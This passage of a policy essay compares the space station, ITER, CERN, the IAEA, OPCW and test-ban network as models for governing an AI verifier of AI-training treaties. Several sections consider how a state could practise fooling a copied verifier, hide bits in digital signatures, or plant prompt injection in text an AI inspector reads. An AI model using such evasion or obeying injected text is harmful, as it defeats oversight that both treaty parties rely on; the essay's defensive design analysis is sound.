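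The leak seemed to have stopped by January 2026, when NASA reported no measurable loss. In early May, after cosmonauts had unloaded a cargo ship through the tunnel, the pressure began to fall again. On 5 June NASA ordered its astronauts into a docked Dragon capsule and told them to prepare for a possible evacuation, but they soon returned to normal work (Billings, 2026, *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*). Five of the seven people on board sheltered in the capsule while two cosmonauts worked on the leak (TRT Haber, *Uzayda acil durum*). The cosmonauts sealed one hole. Roscosmos wanted them to use a saw to reach a second suspected area, but NASA officials objected that this could put more stress on the structure. Roscosmos, which maintained throughout that the crew was safe, paused the work and later abandoned the plan.

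Under the agreement, the United States sets the station's overall safety requirements, but Russia writes the detailed ones for its own modules and has to keep those modules working. So NASA could object to the saw that day and move people into an American spacecraft, but it had no direct control over the repair. As a precaution, it had already been sealing off the American segment whenever the crew opened the tunnel to work with a cargo ship.

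It is still unclear whether Roscosmos has permanently closed the tunnel. According to The Insider, the analyst Georgy Trishkin, citing unnamed sources, wrote on his Telegram channel that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing it permanently. He said cargo ships could still dock there to adjust the station's orbit, but only with the hatch shut. *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, by the space journalist Anatoly Zak, also reported a permanent closure. The head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied on 29 October that there was any plan to mothball the compartment and said it was working as before.

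The next cargo ship's route fits the reports of a closure better than it fits the denial. Progress MS-36 launched on 24 November and docked at a different module, Rassvet, which usually receives crewed ships. Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС* reports that eight of the previous 17 cargo ships had gone to Zvezda, in strict alternation with another module, and that it was Zvezda's turn. This evidence is circumstantial, since a ship may change ports for other reasons.

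If the agencies have closed the tunnel, they have agreed on a response without agreeing on the cause of the problem. That would be a useful precedent for a disputed verdict, since two states might accept a temporary precaution while they argue about the evidence. But both agencies wanted an intact station and neither gained from a wrong diagnosis, whereas a state accused of hiding a training run might benefit from prolonging the argument for seven years.

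### ITER: seven members building one reactor

ITER's members contribute largely by making parts. This lets each government spend its money at home and gives its companies experience with fusion technology. Several countries may also learn to make the same thing. For example, factories in six of the seven members produced superconductor for one set of the reactor's magnets, although fewer suppliers would have been easier to manage.

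The organisation's director-general is responsible for the quality of the components these suppliers make. But the council can move a component from one member to another only if the members concerned consent, so a director-general who loses confidence in a national supplier can't simply take the work elsewhere.

In November 2022 ITER disclosed two serious defects. Corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, which protects the very cold magnets from heat. Sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the hot fuel, also had edges too far from their designed shape to be welded as planned. Korean and European factories had shared the work of making the vessel's nine sections. Workers had to lift one section back out of the assembly pit for repair. The machine was originally due to start operating in 2025, but in July 2024 the management announced that research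 would start in 2034 and estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this came from dividing the work. A single national supplier could have left corrosive residue on the pipes too, and the pandemic and the novelty of the reactor also slowed the project. But when components come from different members, a fault in one can hold up everyone, and the partners have to negotiate over repairs and money. A verifier with one state's software and the other's hardware would have the same weakness. The states would at least need to test the connections between the parts before either had invested years in its own half.

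Russia remained a member of ITER after it invaded Ukraine. In September 2022 the ITER council appointed a new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi. The decision had to be unanimous, so Russia and the governments sanctioning it must all have accepted him. In November, despite European sanctions, a Russian ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across left St Petersburg for the ITER site in France.

The ITER agreement had no clause that let the other members expel Russia. Adding one would have required a unanimous recommendation from the council and ratification by every member, including Russia. Russia could have left, because the agreement entered into force in October 2007 and its ten-year bar on withdrawal expired in 2017. If Russia had given notice in 2022, its withdrawal would have taken effect at the end of 2023, and it would still have owed its contribution to the construction costs. By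 staying, it kept its vote and its place in the research.

Each ITER member must license what it invents for the project to the other members, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. If a component contains a trade secret that a member already had, the ITER Organization may use the secret to build, run and repair the reactor, but the owner only has to do its best to sell the other members a licence or the finished part. No member has to transfer technology in breach of its export controls.

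A joint verifier could use a similar division, with each state letting the other's engineers inspect whatever they need to authenticate the system while keeping unrelated AI techniques private. But it would be much harder to agree on what the engineers need to know about an AI model. A company can often explain how to maintain a pump without revealing how it casts the metal, but an examiner looking for a backdoor may need to know exactly how the model was trained.

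### CERN: cooperation that could end

CERN's members mostly contribute money to a common laboratory rather than supplying separate national parts. Its convention rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its scientific results or otherwise make them available. Because fewer secrets are at stake, members can leave much of the laboratory's management to an international staff who take no instructions from governments.

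Russia took part in CERN as an observer and under a cooperation agreement. CERN's *Council rules of procedure* let two-thirds of all member states grant observer status. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and decided in December 2023 not to renew the cooperation agreement. Cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists lost the access they had through those institutes. Some could stay by joining institutes elsewhere.

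CERN cut some ties with Russia but kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, even though Russia hosts the institute and is its largest member. Ukraine objected. Supporters of the agreement at CERN could point out that the institute has other member states and a separate legal identity, but the distinction between the institute and Russia was partly political.

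The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, kept running. Other groups took over work that Russian teams had done on its detectors, and CERN had to find money to cover planned Russian contributions. Losing Russia was inconvenient and expensive for CERN, but far less serious than losing the engines would be for the space station.

### Why Russia stayed in two of the three

The three cases support the idea that cooperation lasts when neither side can run the facility alone. The space station is the best example. Neither side could easily operate it without the other, and Russia stayed even though it had a legal right to leave and its officials publicly threatened to do so. CERN's members, by contrast, were able to carry on without Russia and did so.

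The legal arrangements also differed, so these three cases can't isolate the effect of dependence. Russia was a full partner in the space station and ITER, and neither agreement allowed the others to expel it. At CERN it had no vote, and its cooperation agreement was ending. The lack of an expulsion clause can explain why the others kept Russia in ITER, but not why Russia chose to stay. Prestige, money already spent and access to research probably influenced that choice, along with any technical dependence.

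A state deciding whether to leave a joint facility can compare the facility's value with the value of whatever it could run by itself. It gives up the difference by leaving, so it will go only if it expects to gain more than that from being outside. For both sides of the space station partnership in 2022, what they could run alone was worth little. Each new American engine raises the value of what the United States could run alone and makes Russian cooperation less necessary.

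### What a departing state could keep

Software changes this calculation because a state can copy it. The space station weighs about 470 tonnes, but a large AI model can fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A state that had held the weights for even a day could leave the agreement with a working verifier, and its partner might never know it had kept a copy.

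ITER's intellectual-property rules would make matters worse if the states copied them directly, because licences already granted continue after a member withdraws. That makes sense for fusion research, where laboratories are meant to keep what they have learned. The space station agreement keeps limits on the use of technical data in force after a partner leaves. But a rival that has just left an arms agreement may not respect those limits, and neither set of rules would get the weights back.

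The copy would help the departing state to cheat. In the example from the first section, the verifier misses 10% of violations. Suppose the state uses its private copy to test 20 ways of disguising a forbidden run, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%. This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts would not be independent and the state could learn from each failure. But if the other state keeps using the same verifier, perhaps with other countries or after the first state rejoins, it may be relying on one that its rival has already learned to fool. To avoid that risk, the other state would have to replace the verifier and test the new one from scratch.

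Even with a working verifier at home, a departing state would get no new logs from its rival's data centres, and the verifier's verdicts would no longer have the rival's consent. The states in a verification agreement depend on each other to keep supplying evidence, however many copies of the software exist.

That dependence protects the agreement only while both states value the information they receive. A state planning to cheat may be glad to lose sight of its rival's computers if that also hides its own. The space station did not have this problem, because losing it would have hurt both sides in much the same way.

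Designers could restore some technical dependence between the states by encrypting the weights and requiring a secret key from each state to start the verifier. This works only if neither state ever has an unencrypted copy. If both train the model on their own machines to check for tampering, as discussed in the previous section, each has an unencrypted copy from the start. This check makes rigging easier to detect, but it conflicts with shared control of a single copy, which makes it harder for either state to leave with the weights.

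The space station agreement also provides for keeping the facility running after a partner withdraws, but only if that partner is Canada. Canada must then give the United States whatever hardware, drawings, software or other items the United States requests to keep the Canadian equipment working, and the two governments negotiate compensation. A verifier agreement could require similar handovers of spare parts and maintenance records. It could not usefully require a departing rival to keep supplying its secrets, and without them the verifier would still work but lack half its evidence.

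### None of the three judges its own members

The space station, ITER and CERN have an easier political task than a verifier would. They produce electricity in orbit, fusion research and particle collisions respectively, and all their members can share in the success. A verifier would have to investigate its own members and announce when one of them had broken an arms agreement, which none of these facilities has to do.

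On the space station, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. ITER members promise to use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes, but they handle problems by consulting one another. If a dispute continues, they can ask the chair of the council to mediate, but arbitration requires further agreement. ITER's independent auditors and management assessors examine the organisation rather than the governments that own it.

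Of the three, CERN comes closest to judging its members' conduct. A state that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote unless the council accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control. Two-thirds of the members can also remove a state that fails to meet its obligations, under a provision reproduced in Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*. But these are obligations to the laboratory, and it is much easier to establish that a state hasn't paid than that it has hidden a training run.

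The verifier in the reference case would accuse one of its two owners about six times a year, and about four of those accusations would be false. The accused state would also help pay for the verifier, supply its evidence and quite possibly house it. International inspectorates have more experience of judging the states that fund them than joint facilities like the space station, ITER and CERN do.

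## Giving the verifier to a neutral international body

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) both inspect the states that fund them. The OPCW checks compliance with the 1993 convention banning chemical weapons. If a similar body ran the verifier, neither rival would own it, and accusations would come from a third party rather than an enemy. But either rival could still try to influence that body.

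### What the body would need

A council of states would need to govern the body, and a rival state could win votes from members that rely on it for loans, arms or trade. A technical secretariat would run the verifier day to day, so a rival would try to place its own people there. In the 1990s, many of the UN inspectors who searched for Iraq's weapons were on loan from their governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Later that year, the UN replaced the inspectorate with one that employed its own staff.

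The body would also need a budget, which a large contributor could withhold. It would depend on a host government to issue visas, supply electricity and police the surrounding area. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. The Dutch protected the OPCW, but a host allied with one rival could help that rival break into the body's systems.

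Legal immunities would stop the host's police and courts from searching the offices, seizing the computers or questioning the staff. They would give little protection against hackers or against a foreign government that imposed sanctions on staff members. The body would also need computers and a model to run on them. The United States controls exports of the best AI chips, so it could delay replacements, and the model's supplier would have even more influence.

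### How the IAEA and the OPCW work

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 35 states: the outgoing board names 13, mainly for their nuclear technology, and the full membership elects 22 | 41 states, which the full membership elects by region for two years |
| Head | The board appoints and the full membership approves; four-year terms without a limit | The full membership appoints on the council's recommendation; four years, renewable once |
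| Council votes | One per state; a simple majority of those voting on most matters, two-thirds on the budget | One per state; two-thirds of all council members on matters of substance |
| Dues | A scale derived from the UN's, which reflects ability to pay | The UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership |
| Staff | Competence first, then members' contributions and geographical spread | Competence first, then geographical spread; citizens of member states only |
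| Finding a violation | Inspectors report through the head, and the board decides | The council and the full membership decide; since 2018 the secretariat can also name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria |

In both bodies the experts gather the evidence, but governments usually decide whether it amounts to a violation. The test-ban organisation leaves that judgement entirely to its members. The voting rules therefore affect which accusations succeed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The vote was 19 to 3, with Russia and China opposed and 11 members abstaining. If the board had needed two-thirds of all its members, as the OPCW's council does, the resolution would have required 24 votes and failed.

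Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that it still could not verify Iran's uranium stocks or rule out diversion, according to the Persian text of his report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. He did not say that Iran had diverted anything. A verifier in the same position would have to answer "cannot tell".

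The timing doesn't prove that the vote caused the attack, which Israel must have planned well beforehand. But the episode does show that a neutral body can't control what other governments do after it announces a violation, and that the accused state can respond by shutting the inspectors out.

### Pressure through money

In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the largest payer had not paid in full and that operations would pause in December. The pause could affect the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to an expert quoted in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel,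 2026). If the United States paid nothing more before Dallafior spoke, its arrears made up about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, worth about five weeks of its budget.

The IAEA has also been short of money. The United States and China together owe 45% of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late (The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026)). In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

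None of this proves that anyone has used money to influence a finding. The State Department would not discuss specific payments to the OPCW but said it valued the organisation's mission and efficient spending (HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026)). The United States has also withheld money from the UN itself, which suggests a general policy rather than a dispute with inspectors. It owed the UN nearly $2.2 billion in January (The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026)) and paid $725 million in September (Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026)).

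Still, a payer can influence a secretariat without making demands, because the staff know who pays their salaries. An IAEA member can also withhold its dues and keep voting, because it risks losing its vote only once it is more than two years in arrears.

If two rival states funded the verifier body equally and one stopped paying, the body would lose half its income. A reserve equal to a full year's budget would cover the shortfall for two years. The rivals could therefore pay several years' dues in advance into a fund from which neither could withdraw money alone.

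### Pressure on the people

The clearest case of a large funder removing an inspectorate's head came in 2002, when the United States led a campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The US government accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was making its case for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

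The head of a verifier body may also want another job. In November 2026 Grossi was running for UN secretary-general. The United States, China and the other three permanent members of the Security Council can each veto a candidate for that post. Iran's Mehr news agency mentioned his candidacy in an article accusing him of again taking a position against Iran. That insinuation is not evidence that he had changed a report. A verifier body could avoid such suspicion by giving its head one long term and barring them from other international posts for some years afterwards.

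Governments also argue about the nationality of more junior staff. The IAEA was preparing to appoint a Russian to a senior post over Ukraine's protests, according to Agerpres' *AIEA se pregătește să numească un responsabil rus într-o funcție de conducere* (2026). Excluding Russians would protect Ukraine's confidence in the agency but reduce Russia's. The rules also let an inspected state refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. A state might similarly try to reject the engineers who knew the verifier's model best.

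The IAEA can sometimes stay neutral by saying less. In September 2026, the head of Russia's nuclear company Rosatom complained that the agency recorded attacks on nuclear plants without saying who was responsible (Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026)). If the agency named an attacker, its staff could lose access to the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. A verifier would not have this option, because it would have to name any state it accused.

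### Two designs from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has written the two most detailed institutional plans for AI, both as legal articles. They go further than Daley's reference case because they would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. They would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

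The first plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes a structure like the OPCW's. Each member would have one vote in a conference, and a council of 15 would oversee an International Superintelligence Agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten. Members would pay on a scale derived from the UN's.

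The United States and China would each have one vote on this council and no veto. With every member present, eight votes could approve a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspicious site) even if the state concerned objected, and ten could appoint or dismiss the agency's head.

The secretariat would choose and update the verification methods. In an emergency, its head could change the computing thresholds immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the council extended it. The council would try to reach consensus and, if it could not do so within 24 hours, would decide by simple majority. The agency could repeat a declared computation at its own facility to check the owner's account of it, and owners would have to switch off any hardware that the agency could not verify (If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*). Under that rule, an inspected state would lose the use of its chips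 if the verdict were "cannot tell", which would give it a strong reason to cooperate. The rule would also make the agency's mistakes very damaging to that state.

MIRI's second plan gives the two rivals far more control. In the revised version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. They pay for the regular budget, appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body and can each veto its decisions. The head can make emergency changes, but these lapse after 30 days unless both states approve them.

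American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site for a supervised training run and approve it in writing before it starts. The technical body sets standards, receives declarations, coordinates, and passes information about declared runs to both governments. Under the first plan, the agency would share such information only if it found a violation. The states do much of the checking themselves, partly with their own intelligence services.

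The second plan would protect the technical body's head better than the OPCW protected Bustani, because neither state alone could dismiss the head. But the post would stay empty if the two states could not agree on a candidate. The council can also approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the rule as written would let either state block an inspection of its own territory.

Neither plan lists an AI verifier among its methods. Adding one to the second plan would require a rule that its verdicts do not count as "decisions" of the technical body, because the accused state could veto a decision. The verifier could send its verdict to both governments at the same time, and the council would decide only how to respond.

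The jointly governed secretariat in Daley's reference case would do more of the checking itself than MIRI's technical body. The two states would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. For the most sensitive tests of the system, he suggests a security-cleared panel that both states trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and say how uncertain they were. He does not explain how the secretariat would vote or who would appoint its head.

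Argentina and Brazil have run something similar since 1991, when the two former nuclear rivals set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Each country appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so neither relies on the joint agency alone. The precedent is encouraging, but it isn't a close match for Washington and Beijing, because Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry when they set up the agency.

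### Where the model would come from

The IAEA can buy a camera from a company in a member state and have its own staff interpret the pictures. With an AI verifier, the developer would already have trained in much of the judgement, so it matters far more who made the verifier than who made the camera.

The body could try to train its own model. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025 and calculate that the chips could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that price, the OPCW's whole annual budget of about $91 million would buy some 2,900 chips, which could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is more than twenty times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, though outside estimates put the largest training runs of that year at several times 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The body might therefore be able to afford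 the computing for a good model, if not a leading one.

Hiring the engineers would be harder. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compares inspectors' salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at leading AI companies. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, over half the OPCW's budget. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it loses expertise. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the body would have to repeat much of the work while people kept leaving. Under either of MIRI's plans, it would also need an exemption to train above 10²⁴ FLOP, and under the second plan either rival could refuse the exemption.

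The international body could avoid the cost of training its own model by using a leading one from an American or Chinese company. But if the company ran the model on its own computers, it would see the secret evidence and could change the model or cut off access, perhaps on its government's orders. The International Criminal Court has faced a limited version of this problem. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

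If the company handed over the weights instead, the body could run the model in isolation. But the company would risk losing its most valuable product, and its home government might know about weaknesses in the model that the other rival did not. The body could take one model from each rival, but it would need a rule for when the models disagreed.

A company in a third country might be acceptable to both rivals, but its model would probably be weaker. Suppose it had double the error rates of the verifier in the reference case, missing 20% of violations and wrongly flagging 4% of compliant runs. It would then make about eight false accusations a year instead of four, and about five out of every six accusations would be false. The company might also depend on American chips or investors, so it could be less independent than its location suggests.

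The cheapest choice is a model with open weights, which anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B from the American company OpenAI. No supplier could take back a copy that the body already held, but a cheating state could practise on the same model. Companies that publish weights also often keep the training data private, so examiners can't trace everything that shaped the model.

An open or weaker model might be good enough to interpret shared sensor data, but auditing secret logs would need a more capable one. To get one, the body would probably have to accept help from one of the rivals it was meant to be independent of, or persuade both rivals to pay much more for a model of its own.

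### How often states choose independent inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an arms control database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones. In the other bilateral cases, the two states inspected each other. International organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did. This offers some support for assigning continuous computer monitoring to such a body.

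In a second analysis, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.74). Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of many such treaties to both sides having the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. They found that verification is weaker in multilateral agreements, even for equally dangerous weapons.

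The scores don't prove that national inspectors do better work. Independence was only one of six variables, and Wan and colleagues chose to give more weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on IAEA inspectors, came fourth with a score of 48.82, so independent inspection can evidently be intrusive. In that case, though, powerful states demanded it of a weaker one.

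The stronger argument for bilateral checking is that the United States and the Soviet Union chose it for nuclear weapons, where the stakes were highest. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each government picked its own inspectors and heard directly from them, and no third country learned its secrets or had a vote on what its inspectors had seen. A neutral body would have to offer the United States and China enough to make giving up these advantages worthwhile.

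A neutral international body could offer findings that are harder to dismiss as an enemy's propaganda, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues count as a main advantage of a neutral secretariat. They also note that states have tended not to demand formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. An AI verifier could trigger these inspections.

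The United States and Russia let inspectors from a neutral body, the OPCW, verify the destruction of their declared chemical weapons stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But both governments had already decided to give up those weapons, whereas the United States and China intend to keep developing AI. If they instead follow the example of the US-Russian missile treaties, in which each side inspected the other, each will want to examine the evidence with its own people and its own verifier.

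## Sharing raw data and letting each state analyse it

If rival states insist on using their own verifiers, they can still share the evidence. They agree which sensors to install, where to put them and what to record. Each government receives an identical copy of the raw monitoring data and a way to check that nobody has altered it. Each government then runs its own verifier on that copy at home and reaches its own verdict.

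Neither state has to trust the other's AI or even see it. China would never have a copy of the American verifier, so its engineers could not search it for blind spots as they could with a jointly built one. The two verifiers might still make the same mistakes, which the next section examines. Both states also have to trust the data, which depends on who runs the sensors, and the inspected state has to be willing to release the readings.

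### The test-ban network

The best working example is the network that monitors nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The network operates anyway, under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna.

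The full network will have 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 80 that test the air for radioactive material, and 16 laboratories. The CTBTO (2026) says it had certified 307 of them by February 2026.

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBTO edition, 2022), host states own and operate the monitoring stations, and the technical secretariat supervises them. The stations send their readings to the secretariat's International Data Centre in Vienna, which must give every member equal access to all the data, raw and processed, and share its methods of analysis with any member that asks. Governments can then study the data at their own national data centres.

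The International Data Centre analyses the readings with software and then with human experts. It lists the events it has located, with margins of error, and screens out those that look like natural events or ordinary human activity. It does not decide whether an event was a bomb test, because final judgements under the treaty "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". A member state can also have the centre run the state's own screening rules or software on the data, and the results count as that state's work. Under a computing agreement, a secretariat's verifier could similarly pick out suspicious cases and leave each government to reach its own verdict on them.

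Daley points out that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades working out and testing ideas that later went into this system. He takes this as evidence that rivals can test monitoring methods together before they agree on a treaty, though he thinks an AI version would have to move much faster.

### What a signature proves

The stations sign their data so that everyone can check that it hasn't been changed. A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The station keeps the private key secret, and everyone else has the public key. Equipment at the station combines the private key with a hash of each batch of readings to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the readings, and the check fails if even one reading has changed.

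Signing the readings, unlike encrypting them, leaves them legible, so the host can see what is leaving its territory. But in the early 1980s the American mathematician Gustavus Simmons showed that a signature can itself carry a secret message. Some signing methods allow many valid signatures for the same data, so whoever builds the device can program it to choose one that encodes a few hidden bits. Methods that allow only one valid signature for each message avoid this.

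A signature can't show that the instrument measured the right thing. If an inspected state attached a power meter to the wrong cable, the meter's signatures would still be valid. An inspected state can also stop sending data. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian naval test range, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

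The test-ban network limits this problem because it has many stations in many countries, and China can't switch off a seismometer in Kazakhstan. A data centre's logs have no such outside source, because every machine that records them is in the inspected state's building.

### A faint signal from Lop Nur

The test-ban network works well for large explosions. In February 2013, more than 90 of its stations recorded a nuclear test that North Korea itself announced. A much weaker signal in 2020 has led to opposite conclusions.

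At 9:18 UTC on 22 June that year, the network detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site. Station PS23 in Kazakhstan picked up the signal (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test that day. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026).

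NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the signal independently and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. The compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the sideways shear waves. Explosions produce that pattern, but earthquakes sometimes do too. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said the signal was weak and came from a single station (Connecticut Public, 2026). Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

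The CTBTO said it could not assess the cause with confidence from these data alone. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The coordinates it gave for the two events are almost 60 km apart. The treaty limits an inspection area to 50 km across, so a single inspection could not have covered both points even if the treaty had been in force.

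The US claims that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the recording can't test this. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 200-tonne test would then look like one of 5 to 10 tonnes. Someone who thinks China could have built such a cavity will take the faint signal more seriously than someone who doubts it. Washington may also have intelligence that it hasn't published.

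Sharing the data did at least let a laboratory in a third country look for the signal itself and publish its doubts, which nobody outside the US government could have done with a classified intelligence report. But two national verifiers with the same data could disagree in the same way, or both correctly answer "cannot tell".

### Open Skies

Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, member states, which numbered 34 at their peak, flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photographed it with sensors that the members had approved in advance. Officials from the observed state joined the flights. The observing and observed states both received the images, and any other member could get copies for the cost of duplication. A small country with no suitable aircraft could therefore study the same pictures of a Russian airbase as the Pentagon did.

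The Open Skies treaty limited ordinary photographs to a resolution of about 30 cm, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. This protected secrets at the point of collection, because nobody can extract details that the camera never recorded. A computing agreement could similarly use power meters that record only hourly totals. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even this modest exchange did not survive worsening relations between them.

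### Bringing the verifiers to the data

Governments can share seismic readings because the readings contain few secrets. The records of an AI data centre, however, include customers' questions, engineers' methods and sometimes the weights of a company's best model. No government would send those to a rival. Coarser sensors would record fewer secrets, but they would not help if the verifier needed the details.

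One solution is to leave the data where they are and bring each state's computers to them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft Naci Cankaya wrote at MIRI, describes how this might work. The design is also called Glass Perimeter, because the two sides' equipment connects only through glass fibre. Suppose the data centre is in China, the United States is inspecting it, and a customer asks a chatbot a question.

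1. The question enters the building and the answer leaves it through optical fibre. An optical splitter, which is essentially two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a small American device called a network tap.
2. The tap computes a hash of each slice of traffic and sends out only the hashes. It doesn't interpret the traffic or know where one answer ends and the next begins.
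3. Another splitter gives China a copy of everything the tap sends. China computes the same hashes to make sure that nothing else is leaving. It also retransmits the signal through its own electronics at controlled times, so the tap can't hide a message in the light or its timing. A further splitter lets the United States check that China passed on the hashes unchanged.
4. China stores the original traffic with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
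5. Later, the United States picks some hashes at random and requests an audit over a link that carries signals only inwards. China must put the matching data into a sealed room in the same building, along with the model and the settings it used. If the data don't produce the original hash, China has failed the audit.
6. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each group runs the calculation again to see whether it gives the same answer, then checks whether the work was allowed.
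7. The three groups compare results. If they agree, a signed verdict leaves the room and both states receive it. If they don't, nothing leaves and the states investigate.

An AI verifier would be used in step 6. Ordinary software can check that the chatbot was on a list of approved models, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya leaves the choice of software open and warns that an AI inspector must resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text it reads). Vulnerability to prompt injection is a serious weakness here because the inspected state supplies the text.

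The main advantage is that the two states don't have to trust the same chip. The alternative would be a single data centre that both trusted, perhaps in a neutral country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this would require confidence in every company along the chip supply chain and perhaps years of joint work. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, which they can do with a microscope.

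Cankaya also describes a way to use fast chips that even their owner distrusts. A small, trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the answer China claims to have got. A rigged chip can still get the calculation wrong, but it has no information about which false result would match China's claim.

Requiring agreement in step 7 protects China's secrets, because the American computers can't send out anything that the Chinese ones haven't also produced. It also lets China block an unwelcome verdict by making its own computers disagree. The United States would learn that something had gone wrong, but not what. The draft says that disagreement should start an investigation, but leaves its form to the negotiators.

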